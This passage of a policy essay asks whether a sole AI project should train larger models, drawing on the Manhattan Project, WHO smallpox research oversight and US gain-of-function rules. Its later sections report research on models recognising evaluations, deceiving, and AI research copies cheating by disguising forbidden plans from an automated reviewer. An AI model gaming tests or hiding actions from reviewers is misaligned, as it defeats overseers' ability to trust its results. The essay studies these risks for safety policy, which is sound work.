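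### Which failings count as fixed

Following possibilism can be disastrous. In one version of the story discussed in the encyclopedia, the student would commit suicide after getting no job offers. A possibilist still has to say that the professor ought to agree, although everyone knows she won't write the comments. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write. Some possibilists accept that a friend who knows her habits should advise her to decline, because the friend can't make her write.

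The main complaint about actualism is that it excuses people for having a bad character. In an extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today. A leader makes the same kind of argument when she says she must scale up now because she would otherwise do it more recklessly next year.

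Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but their view doesn't fully excuse the leader who would hurry next year. They thought Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to agree and then write. These obligations seem to contradict each other, since he can't meet both. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they answer that if he did agree and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, so he would have no obligation to decline. By the same reasoning, the leader ought to scale now if her only choice is what to do today. But she also ought to wait and keep waiting, and if she did, she would no longer have that reason to scale now.

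According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of intermediate views called securitism counts a prediction about a person's later conduct only if she lacks a certain kind of control over it now. Smith had earlier proposed a test that can be used for this control, which asks whether the person would do the later act if she now wanted to. For the project's leaders, the question is whether they would hold off for two years if they resolved today to do so. If they would, next year's scale-up is only a plan they are free to drop, and they can't use it as an excuse for acting sooner.

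The prediction deserves more weight if their resolve would fail whatever they decided today, and it may well be realistic. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, though it cited its competitors, which a sole project could not do. Forethought thinks the checks on a single project would be easier to abandon than those competitors impose on each other, because the project's checks would be a matter of policy and its survival would not depend on them.

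Leaders who doubt their own resolve can try to strengthen it. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could spend the evening playing video games and still give money to charity tomorrow, but who would actually give only if he spent the evening reading about charity. Under possibilism he may play, since he could still give the money, but under actualism he should read. An actualist would likewise tell leaders who expect their resolve to weaken to accept binding commitments or outside review now, if that would keep them from scaling up later. They can treat their weakness as fixed only if no such step would work.

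A successor is different because her choices are not the current leader's. Possibilism concerns what a person could do herself, so even a possibilist can treat a successor's decision as part of the circumstances if the current leader can't influence it. The successor is then like a latent rival, and the leader needs the same kind of evidence about her. Suppose there is an even chance that a successor would train the same model a year from now, and that otherwise nobody would train it within the 24-month horizon. Training it now then brings the model forward by an average of 18 months instead of 24, so the prospect of a successor excuses a quarter of the harm.

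A government that appoints the project's leaders can't use this excuse so easily. If it predicts that the next head will be reckless, it can appoint someone else or limit the job's powers. An outgoing government that expects to lose an election has a better claim to it, since voters will choose who makes the next appointment. But it should still consider that if it trains the larger model now, a reckless successor will inherit that model and staff who know how to build it, and can start work on a more dangerous one straight away.

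## Two precedents: the atomic bomb after 1944 and smallpox virus research

No AI project has yet lost all its rivals, so there is no direct evidence of how its leaders and staff would respond. The closest historical case is the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was nowhere near building one, but almost everyone on the project kept working. By contrast, the officials who oversee smallpox virus research ask whether the work still requires live virus, regardless of what other laboratories might do.

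### A bomb to deter a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany in 1933, worried about nuclear weapons before almost anyone else. After German chemists split uranium atoms in late 1938, he feared that Hitler's government would use the discovery to build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another.

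Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool in 1939, reached the same conclusion. The Independent quotes him as writing that he feared "someone would put the idea into practice", and that it did not occur to him that he would do it himself. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", which Miller (2005) excerpts in *leaving manhatten project*, he explains that he overcame his reluctance by convincing himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

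Rotblat's argument goes further than the replaceability defense, because he thought the world would be safer if both the Allies and Germany had the bomb than if only Germany did. But it depends just as much on a rival, since without a German bomb there was nothing to deter.

### What the Allies learned in 1944

Rotblat arrived in early 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he could see from the beginning that his reason for coming did not really justify his being there. He stayed because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he describes how that fear faded. He reasoned that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were not going to be first.

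This was a sensible way to estimate a rival's progress, though a rival with a better method could have proved him wrong. Better evidence came in November 1944 from the Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and soldiers who had been following the armies across Europe to find out what German physicists were doing. In Strasbourg they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a member of the German uranium project, and concluded from them that Germany had no serious bomb program. German officials had in fact decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war, so the Allies had spent more than two years racing a rival that had dropped out. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but it shows how long people can go on believing in a competitor when both sides work in secret.

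When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear.

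Because the security officers kept Rotblat quiet, his departure had little of the influence on colleagues that Glover hoped a refusal might have. It did not noticeably slow the project, and Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb. They tested the bomb in New Mexico on July 16. American planes bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki three days later.

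### Why almost everyone stayed

Rotblat learned his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations, some before he announced his decision and some much later. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to put off the debate until peace returned, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat described all these people as scientists with a social conscience, and thought they were a minority. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

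This is a single account, written forty years later by the man who left, and it may be unfair to those who stayed. But Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, judged himself in much the same way. He told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of the German danger, and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He thought his mistake was forgetting why he had started.

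Curiosity and fear for one's career explain why someone stays in a dangerous project, but they do little to justify the danger. The hope of ending the war does justify it, if the facts support that hope. All three reasons can apply even if no rival is building a bomb.

Robert Wilson, another Los Alamos physicist, remembered a reason closer to the safety motives of AI developers. He had called a meeting at the laboratory to discuss what the bomb would mean for the world. Oppenheimer argued that the countries about to found the United Nations needed to know such a weapon existed, or they would design the new organization for a world without it. This persuaded Wilson that finishing quickly would help prevent future wars. But the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, 1945, almost three weeks before the first test. The work continued even though the project had missed the deadline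 that was the reason for hurrying.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their urgent tasks and had more time to argue about the consequences. In June, a committee of seven, chaired by the refugee physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the War Department the Franck Report. They recalled that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so fast. They opposed using it on Japan without warning and suggested first demonstrating it to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island.

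Franck's committee also considered keeping the bomb secret for longer. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to catch up with America. Without a demonstration, those countries would have to guess whether a bomb could work, and might enter the race later and more reluctantly. The committee thought this delay might be worth far more than using the first, fairly inefficient bombs on Japan. Only a project with no close rival could make this argument, because American secrecy would not have delayed anyone if Germany had been about to test its own bomb.

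Four senior physicists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, considered a demonstration of the bomb that same month. They reported that they could think of none likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman. In the final version, dated July 17, he and 69 other scientists explained that they had feared the United States might be attacked with atomic bombs, and that its only defense might be to strike back with its own. Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. The petition went through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

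Franck's committee and the petitioners argued about the bomb's use and did not ask the government to stop building it. By then there was little else to argue about, since the first test took place the day before the petition was dated. The scientists who had told Rotblat that the debate should begin after the test were left with exactly three weeks to hold it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### A new purpose and a new rival

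The war with Japan was a new reason to finish the bomb, and it did not depend on a rival building one, since Japan had small nuclear research efforts but no prospect of a weapon. The claim was that the bomb would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths than the alternatives, which included a continued blockade, softer surrender terms, a Soviet attack and the invasion that American commanders had planned for November. Historians still disagree about whether it did. Even if the claim was right, it could justify only a weapon for that war, not the American nuclear work that continued after Japan surrendered in August 1945.

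The Soviet Union replaced Germany as the rival, but General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had it in mind well before then. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat could not vouch for the exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Szilard recalled that in May 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told him that having the bomb would make Russia more manageable in Europe.

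Groves and Byrnes wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, and a bomb gave them the largest advantage while the Soviets did not have one. They were not using the replaceability defense, which would have required them to argue that the Soviets would soon build a bomb whatever America did.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, but that date is weak evidence of when it would have had one if the Americans had stopped in 1944, because the American project sped up the Soviet one. Spies at Los Alamos gave Soviet scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which they copied for their first test, and Stalin made the program an urgent priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviets had started a small program during the war, so they might well have built a bomb eventually, but nobody can say how much later.

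Anyone at Los Alamos who cited the Soviet Union instead of Germany as the reason to continue needed new evidence about how far the Soviets had got and what they would do if the project stopped. The fear of Germany had been well founded in 1939, but it did not establish either point about the Soviets in 1945.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Los Alamos was building the bomb during a war that killed thousands of people a day, so if the bomb could shorten the war, any delay meant more deaths. A sole AI project in peacetime might also argue that its technology could save lives, but it would not be fighting an enemy. The projects also differ in purpose, because nobody built the atomic bomb to learn how to make atomic bombs safe, whereas a developer that trains a larger model for safety research is at least trying to reduce the kind of danger it creates.

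The scientists at Los Alamos had an easier problem than AI developers do in one respect. Barring an accident, a finished bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. This is partly why the scientists could treat building the bomb and using it as separate decisions. A sufficiently capable AI model might do harm without anyone deciding to use it, for instance by escaping during training.

The number of people who stayed is also weak evidence about motives, because most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb and so had no reason to reconsider when Germany failed to build one. The evidence about motives comes from a few scientists who knew the purpose and later wrote or talked about their motives. It shows that conscientious people can join a dangerous project for one reason and stay after that reason has gone. We can't tell from a single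 case how often this happens, or whether people on an AI project that lost its rivals openly, by treaty, would do the same.

### Who may work with smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the disease's natural spread in 1977. A year later a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, apparently after virus escaped from a laboratory there. In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated.

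Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples of variola virus, which causes smallpox, or transferred them to one of two authorized collections. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is at VECTOR, a Russian state research center near Novosibirsk. These are the only known stocks, but others could exist. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that 16 forgotten vials turned up at an American facility in 2014. Six contained live virus, and officials later destroyed them in front of witnesses.

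Researchers need the WHO's permission for any work with live variola virus and must do it in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two centers. The centers submit proposals to the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, whose members come from every WHO region. In 2018 the committee assessed ten ongoing projects, and the WHO's secretariat then approved them. The committee also reviews progress each year and reports to the Assembly. WHO inspectors visit both sites every two years.

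Other laboratories may hold fragments of the virus's DNA, but no more than 20 percent of its genome. The WHO's current rules also prohibit genetically engineering the virus or trying to make live virus from DNA. Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the committee had once voted to let researchers insert a fluorescent marker into the virus, which would have helped them test possible drugs faster.

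An American laboratory would gain nothing under this system by saying that the Russians would run the same experiment anyway, because the committee reviews both laboratories' work and can turn both down. The committee has to decide whether research that is essential for public health requires live virus.

### What still requires live virus

The WHO has accepted four main purposes for smallpox virus research: sequencing the virus's genome, developing diagnostic tests, improving vaccines and finding antiviral drugs. According to a WHO slide presentation, its research program for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing 40 of the samples at CDC and 50 at VECTOR, and improving tests at both laboratories. Drugs are the hardest of the four to develop without live virus. Nobody has smallpox any more, so researchers cannot test drugs on patients and rely heavily on experiments with the virus in cells and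 animals. Vaccines are different because manufacturers make them from vaccinia, a related and much milder virus.

In September 2018 the WHO asked the committee's members which of these purposes still needed live virus. Most thought that developing safer vaccines did not, beyond the studies the WHO had already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests, but most thought that developing antiviral drugs still needed it. American regulators had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, that July, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently.

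Five years later the committee took a broader view. According to WHO's *根除天花* (2024), a report on smallpox eradication, the committee concluded in October 2023 that live virus was still essential for carrying out its recommendations on diagnostics, vaccines and drugs. It thought conditions had changed because fewer people were immune to smallpox, more had weakened immune systems, and biotechnology had made it possible to build viruses from scratch. Mpox, a related disease, had spread around the world since 2022, and the committee worried that existing vaccines and drugs might not contain a more contagious virus of the same family. It considered new vaccines, such as mRNA vaccines, crucial for controlling smallpox if it returned.

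The committee's latest findings are from its November 2024 meeting. WHO reported that the committee had reviewed proposals for mRNA vaccines and recommended further research. The committee asked both centers to develop more antiviral drugs, partly because tecovirimat had stopped working in rare cases where mpox patients needed long treatment. It also wanted work on rapid diagnostic tests to continue, but with as little live virus as possible.

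### Why the virus still exists

The Assembly resolved in 1996 that the two centers should destroy their stocks by the end of June 1999, subject to a final decision. Before that date, WHO surveyed its members. Of the 79 countries that replied, 74 favored destruction and one opposed it. WHO's expert advisers were less united, as five wanted to keep to the 1999 date while others wanted a later review first.

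The two countries that held the virus resisted destroying it. In 1999 the World Health Assembly let them keep the stocks longer, until 2002 at the latest, and asked for a new group of experts to establish "what research, if any" was necessary before countries could agree on a date for destroying them (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001). The research was not finished by 2002. The next resolution, printed in the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication*, again let the countries keep the stocks only temporarily and required research to be time-limited, but it replaced the deadline with a promise to propose a new one when the results allowed a consensus.

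Under the 1999 resolution, permission to keep the virus would end in 2002 unless the Assembly renewed it. Since 2002 the centers have been allowed to keep the virus until the Assembly agrees on a date for destroying it, so they keep it if countries cannot agree. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but again set no date. In 2019 it considered extending the research for up to five more years. In 2024, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research on smallpox and mpox, with another review planned for 2029 or sooner.

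Distrust also makes it harder to agree on a date for destroying the virus. Before a vote in 2014, The Independent reported that tension over Ukraine was likely to make Russia and the United States each more suspicious that the other would secretly keep some. Researchers then built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, and the committee heard of this in 2016. Their work gave governments another reason to hesitate, because destroying the two collections can no longer guarantee that the virus is gone. Someone with the necessary skills could rebuild it from published sequences, which makes them a latent rival.

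These arguments about defending against somebody else's virus may justify having drugs and vaccines ready, but each experiment still has to contribute to that preparation. The committee does not approve a risky experiment on the grounds that a terrorist might perform it anyway.

The system also depends on the two governments it oversees to cooperate. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO, which makes it less certain that the WHO can keep supervising the laboratory in Atlanta.

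### The charge that "essential" keeps growing

Some health campaigners think the WHO's review has become a way of postponing destruction indefinitely. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, delivered in 2012 on behalf of three organizations, the People's Health Movement argued that a major review the year before had effectively found the research program to be near its end. It said the number of projects should therefore have been falling towards zero, but was rising. It called the need for more sequencing "undoubtedly satisfied". Third World Network, another of the three organizations, called destruction "long-planned but postponed" and more urgent than before in its briefing *Smallpox Eradication* (2012).

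Later events partly support the critics. The committee assessed ten projects in 2018 and twelve in 2023, so the number did not fall, though it doesn't measure how dangerous the projects are. WHO reported that all the live-virus proposals approved in 2013 and 2014 were requests to extend existing work. Sequencing was still on both laboratories' lists a decade after the critics thought it was finished, and in 2023 the committee asked for the remaining samples to be sequenced too. In 2018 most members thought vaccines no longer needed new live-virus work, but in 2023 the committee's recommendations again included vaccine work for which it called live virus essential.

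The search for drugs is the most instructive case. In 2018 the committee wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. American regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, and Russia approved another, NIOCH-14, in 2022. But brincidofovir had safety problems that might keep doctors from using it widely, and NIOCH-14 worked much like tecovirimat, so the committee asked for more drugs. Each step was reasonable, and a better second drug could help a patient with resistant smallpox. But if every product's shortcomings justify another project, the research could continue indefinitely.

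Critics of the research must also weigh its benefits. During the mpox epidemic, several countries used vaccines and drugs that researchers had developed against smallpox. By early 2025, WHO had counted 124,753 laboratory-confirmed mpox cases in 128 countries since 2022. Some of that protection, especially the vaccines, might have been available without live variola virus, but the committee could not have known in 2012 how useful the work would be.

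Scientists had published complete sequences of the smallpox virus by 1994. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, in its comments on the WHO's 2024 report, mistakenly claims that the virus had not been sequenced by 1996, and that nobody could have rebuilt it if governments had destroyed the stocks that year. The movement's argument about safety is better. WHO inspectors have consistently judged the two laboratories safe, but they keep finding things to improve, and keeping the virus carries some risk of an accident for as long as the research lasts.

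### The American rule for pandemic pathogens

The WHO's committee decides how to use smallpox virus, which was dangerous long before anyone studied it. Some virologists create new dangers, for example by making a flu virus spread more easily between mammals to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Training a more capable AI model for safety research is more like the flu work than the smallpox work, because the research itself creates the danger.

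In October 2014 the American government paused funding for some of this work. In January 2017 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP 2017) set out conditions for resuming it, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then adopted in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The framework applied to research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen that had been made more contagious or deadly, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It exempted surveillance and vaccine production.

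HHS required a project to meet all eight of its criteria, including sound science, a safe laboratory and benefits that justified the risks. The fourth was that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. Large expected benefits therefore could not make up for ignoring a safer method that worked just as well. For AI, this *necessity test* would mean showing that existing or smaller systems could not answer a safety question.

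HHS lists only three projects that it reviewed under the framework. For the first two, reviewers found that no safer method would work as well, recommended changes to reduce the risks, and allowed funding to resume in 2019. They approved part of the third with extra precautions, but the funding agency moved all the money to approaches that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

That third decision shows a weakness in the test's wording. A dangerous experiment may be the only way to answer the exact question its designers ask, even when a safer experiment could answer a slightly different question that would be nearly as useful. Reviewers who accept the applicants' question can approve the dangerous experiment without considering the safer one. The framework did separately require reviewers to weigh overall risks and benefits, which gave them a chance to notice the alternative.

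A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an order on May 5 directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Officials took more than a year to do so.

The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, which replaces both the 2017 guidance and the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could seriously damage society. A project that might fit this definition can get federal money only after an independent body reviews it and confirms that it doesn't.

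Under the 2017 framework, a researcher could get funding for a dangerous experiment by showing, among other things, that no safer method would answer the question. The government will not fund research that meets the new policy's definition of dangerous, even if it is the only way to answer an important question. But the policy tells officials to weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and drugs against the harm, which may leave some room for argument about what counts as dangerous.

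The ban covers only federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. The independent body will write its own criteria, so it could bring back a test of alternatives for borderline projects. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed rules. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work remains in force until those rules are issued and the review system is in place.

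## Reasons to scale that need no rival

Under the 2017 American framework, a virologist could not get funding for a dangerous experiment by pointing to what other laboratories were doing. The experiment needed its own justification, and so does scaling up by a sole project. Its leaders could argue that some failures appear only in larger models, that a more capable model would be a better safety researcher, that people will die during the delay, or that computing power would build up during a pause and make later progress dangerously abrupt. None of these reasons depends on a rival, but losing its rivals changes how strong each one is for the project.

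### Failures that might appear only in larger models

A safety team that asks for a larger model to study is claiming that some dangerous behavior is missing from existing models or too weak to study in them, that a larger model would show it, and that researchers would recognize it.

The best evidence for the first claim concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). The study used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is reading a test or a real request. The probes did better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies the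 signal by about the same factor. A developer could use such a law to forecast how well its next model would recognize tests.

Nine months later, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reported that the power law did not hold within the three model families tested, which included 11 models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the strongest signal varied irregularly with size or was weaker in larger models. Both results could be right, because a trend across families may come partly from differences in how companies trained them. But for now nobody can reliably predict a model's evaluation awareness from its size.

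Deception has no simple relation to size either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that larger open models tended to be less deceptive when answering harmless questions, but size explained only about a third of the variation. Results for newer models were mixed. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were generally less deceptive than its Qwen2.5 models, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more deceptive than GPT-4o.

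*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers some support for studying larger models. It examined whether a model's errors are consistent or vary from one attempt to the next. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but at least as erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. A team that studied only small models on easy questions might therefore misjudge how a large one fails on hard ones. But reasoning length predicted erratic errors better than model size did, and researchers can vary reasoning length in a model they already have.

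Researchers haven't tested the power law on all the existing large models either. The largest model in the study that found it had 70 billion parameters, and Meta released one with 405 billion in 2024. A frontier project could test whether the trend continues in its own existing models before training new ones.

Many failures also appear in small models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten of them in models with about two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, seeking power, hiding uncertainty and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Researchers can also create failures on purpose. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. When asked about other subjects, the models gave misaligned answers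 27 to 35 percent of the time.

A deliberately damaged model may not fail the same way as one that goes wrong on its own. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may be too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a test for them, yet become dangerous in stronger successors. This is the best argument for larger models, since researchers can't deliberately reproduce a failure they haven't thought of. They add that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, but researchers can look for many of those by giving existing models longer tasks.

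Even if a larger model would fail in a new way, training it may not teach researchers what they need to know. Suppose a project thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its next model will be deceptive, and the trained model passes its safety tests. If an honest model would pass 95 percent of the time and a deceptive one only 10 percent, this result lowers the chance of deception to under 3 percent. But a deceptive model that recognizes the tests might pass 90 percent of the time. In that case, the same result lowers the chance only to 19 percent, so the project has learned almost nothing from building a possibly dangerous model.

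Evaluation awareness is an awkward reason to scale up. If a larger model is more likely to recognize tests, researchers have more reason to study it but can learn less from its good behavior. They would learn more from a clear failure, but they can't count on seeing one. They most need a test that a deceptive model can't recognize, and they can work on that with models they have deliberately made deceptive, because they already know those models are deceptive.

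The need to learn how the next generation of models fails is a weaker reason to scale for a project without rivals. A company with close rivals may need to know this because that generation is coming whatever the company does, whereas a sole project's next generation will exist only if the project builds it. The project's leaders may well be right to reply that they will have to build it some day to get the benefits of AI, and that they will then learn things they could not have learned from a smaller model. But they would learn the same things by training the model in five years, when they would have better tests.

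### An AI researcher to work on safety

A more capable model could also do safety research itself. This is a reason to scale only if AI systems can do useful safety work, people can tell when that work is sound, and existing models aren't good enough to do it.

Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that AI systems can do this work. For each of the ten failures, they had five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small model that showed that failure. The copies started from a shared survey of earlier research. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and spent about half an hour training the small model on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure and shared the score with all five copies. The copies repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

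The rules made it hard to succeed by a shortcut. The copies could not use a stronger model's answers as training data or see the test questions. The score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it failed to improve the result on even one test. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test that had been hidden from the copies. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models in nearly all of the automated audits, in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation.

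The team then asked 28 human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, for ideas for fixing the same failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the copies took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the copies tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores also partly reflects luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. Still, the comparison shows that AI systems can produce promising methods far more cheaply than people can. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to run, and the team paid its human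 researchers $150 an hour.

The team also confirmed that the copies cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the copies resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The team warned that these copies were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more determined to score well might tamper with the scoring.

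All ten failures already had public tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider tasks that have no such test and where people struggle to judge whether an answer is right. They set aside the cases where the AI sabotages its own research, or where it finds no solution and everyone knows it. In the remaining case, an honest AI makes systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, so the developers become confident that the next model is safe when it isn't.

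If developers can't tell good safety research from bad, a larger, more capable AI assistant would not necessarily solve that problem, and could make it worse by producing mistakes that are harder to spot. Better ways of checking research would help more. Without them, the developers also couldn't tell whether the larger model had improved the research.

The experiment's success is good news for anyone who hopes to automate safety research, but it weakens the case for training a larger model to do it, because Opus 4.8 already existed and Anthropic has since released stronger models. In a second experiment, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the fully trained version Anthropic released.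 The gap in capability was small and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could align a far stronger one. Still, Sonnet 5 did not need to be more capable than the model it was improving.

A developer could reply that extra copies of an existing model soon stop adding much, and there is some evidence for this. On sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98 percent of the methods were variations on one approach. A more capable model might have more original ideas. But Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only ideas that another AI system judged novel, and the winning methods then scored well above the human ideas for novelty. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Letting the copies read one another's results also seemed to improve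 their work, although the team tested this only once. All these changes are far less dangerous than training a larger model.

AI labor mainly saves time, and a sole project is under less pressure to save it. If a stronger model would finish a piece of safety research in one month and an existing model would take six, a company four months ahead of a rival may need the stronger one. A sole project can usually wait the extra five months. It can also spend the money for a billion-dollar training run on an existing model's work instead. At $4 an hour, that would buy 250 million hours, about as many as 125,000 people work in a year, though the experiments would also need chips.

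Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because capability is easier to measure. A company in a race can do little about that, but a sole project can stop increasing capability until alignment catches up.

### When a safer model is only a more capable one

A sole project might cite a larger model's better safety scores as a benefit of scaling, but whether they are a benefit depends on what the tests measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve ability tests into a single capability score for each of a group of chat models, then checked whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on common safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to rank lower on safety.

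| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
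| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four safety tests correlated with general capability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety. Models that knew more about ethics did not necessarily behave better, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

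These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the relationships may have changed, but they are still a good reason to distrust a safety gain that comes from scaling alone. If a project's new model scores ten points higher on a test like ETHICS, it may only have become better at understanding the questions. A company with a close rival might not worry about the extra capability, since the rival would soon have it too. A sole project would be adding capability, and any harm that results, that would not otherwise exist.

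The 2026 experiment on automated researchers gives more direct evidence that people can improve safety without making a model more capable, because the team compared each small model with itself before and after training. But its capability check rejected only methods that made a model less capable, so a method that passed could have made the model more capable. The larger spillover into capability probably comes from the automated researchers themselves. If someone replaced the safety tests with tests of programming skill, the same five automated researchers could spend 48 hours trying to make the model a better programmer.

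### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, makes the most detailed case that waiting is dangerous. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, building it sooner would prevent many of these deaths.

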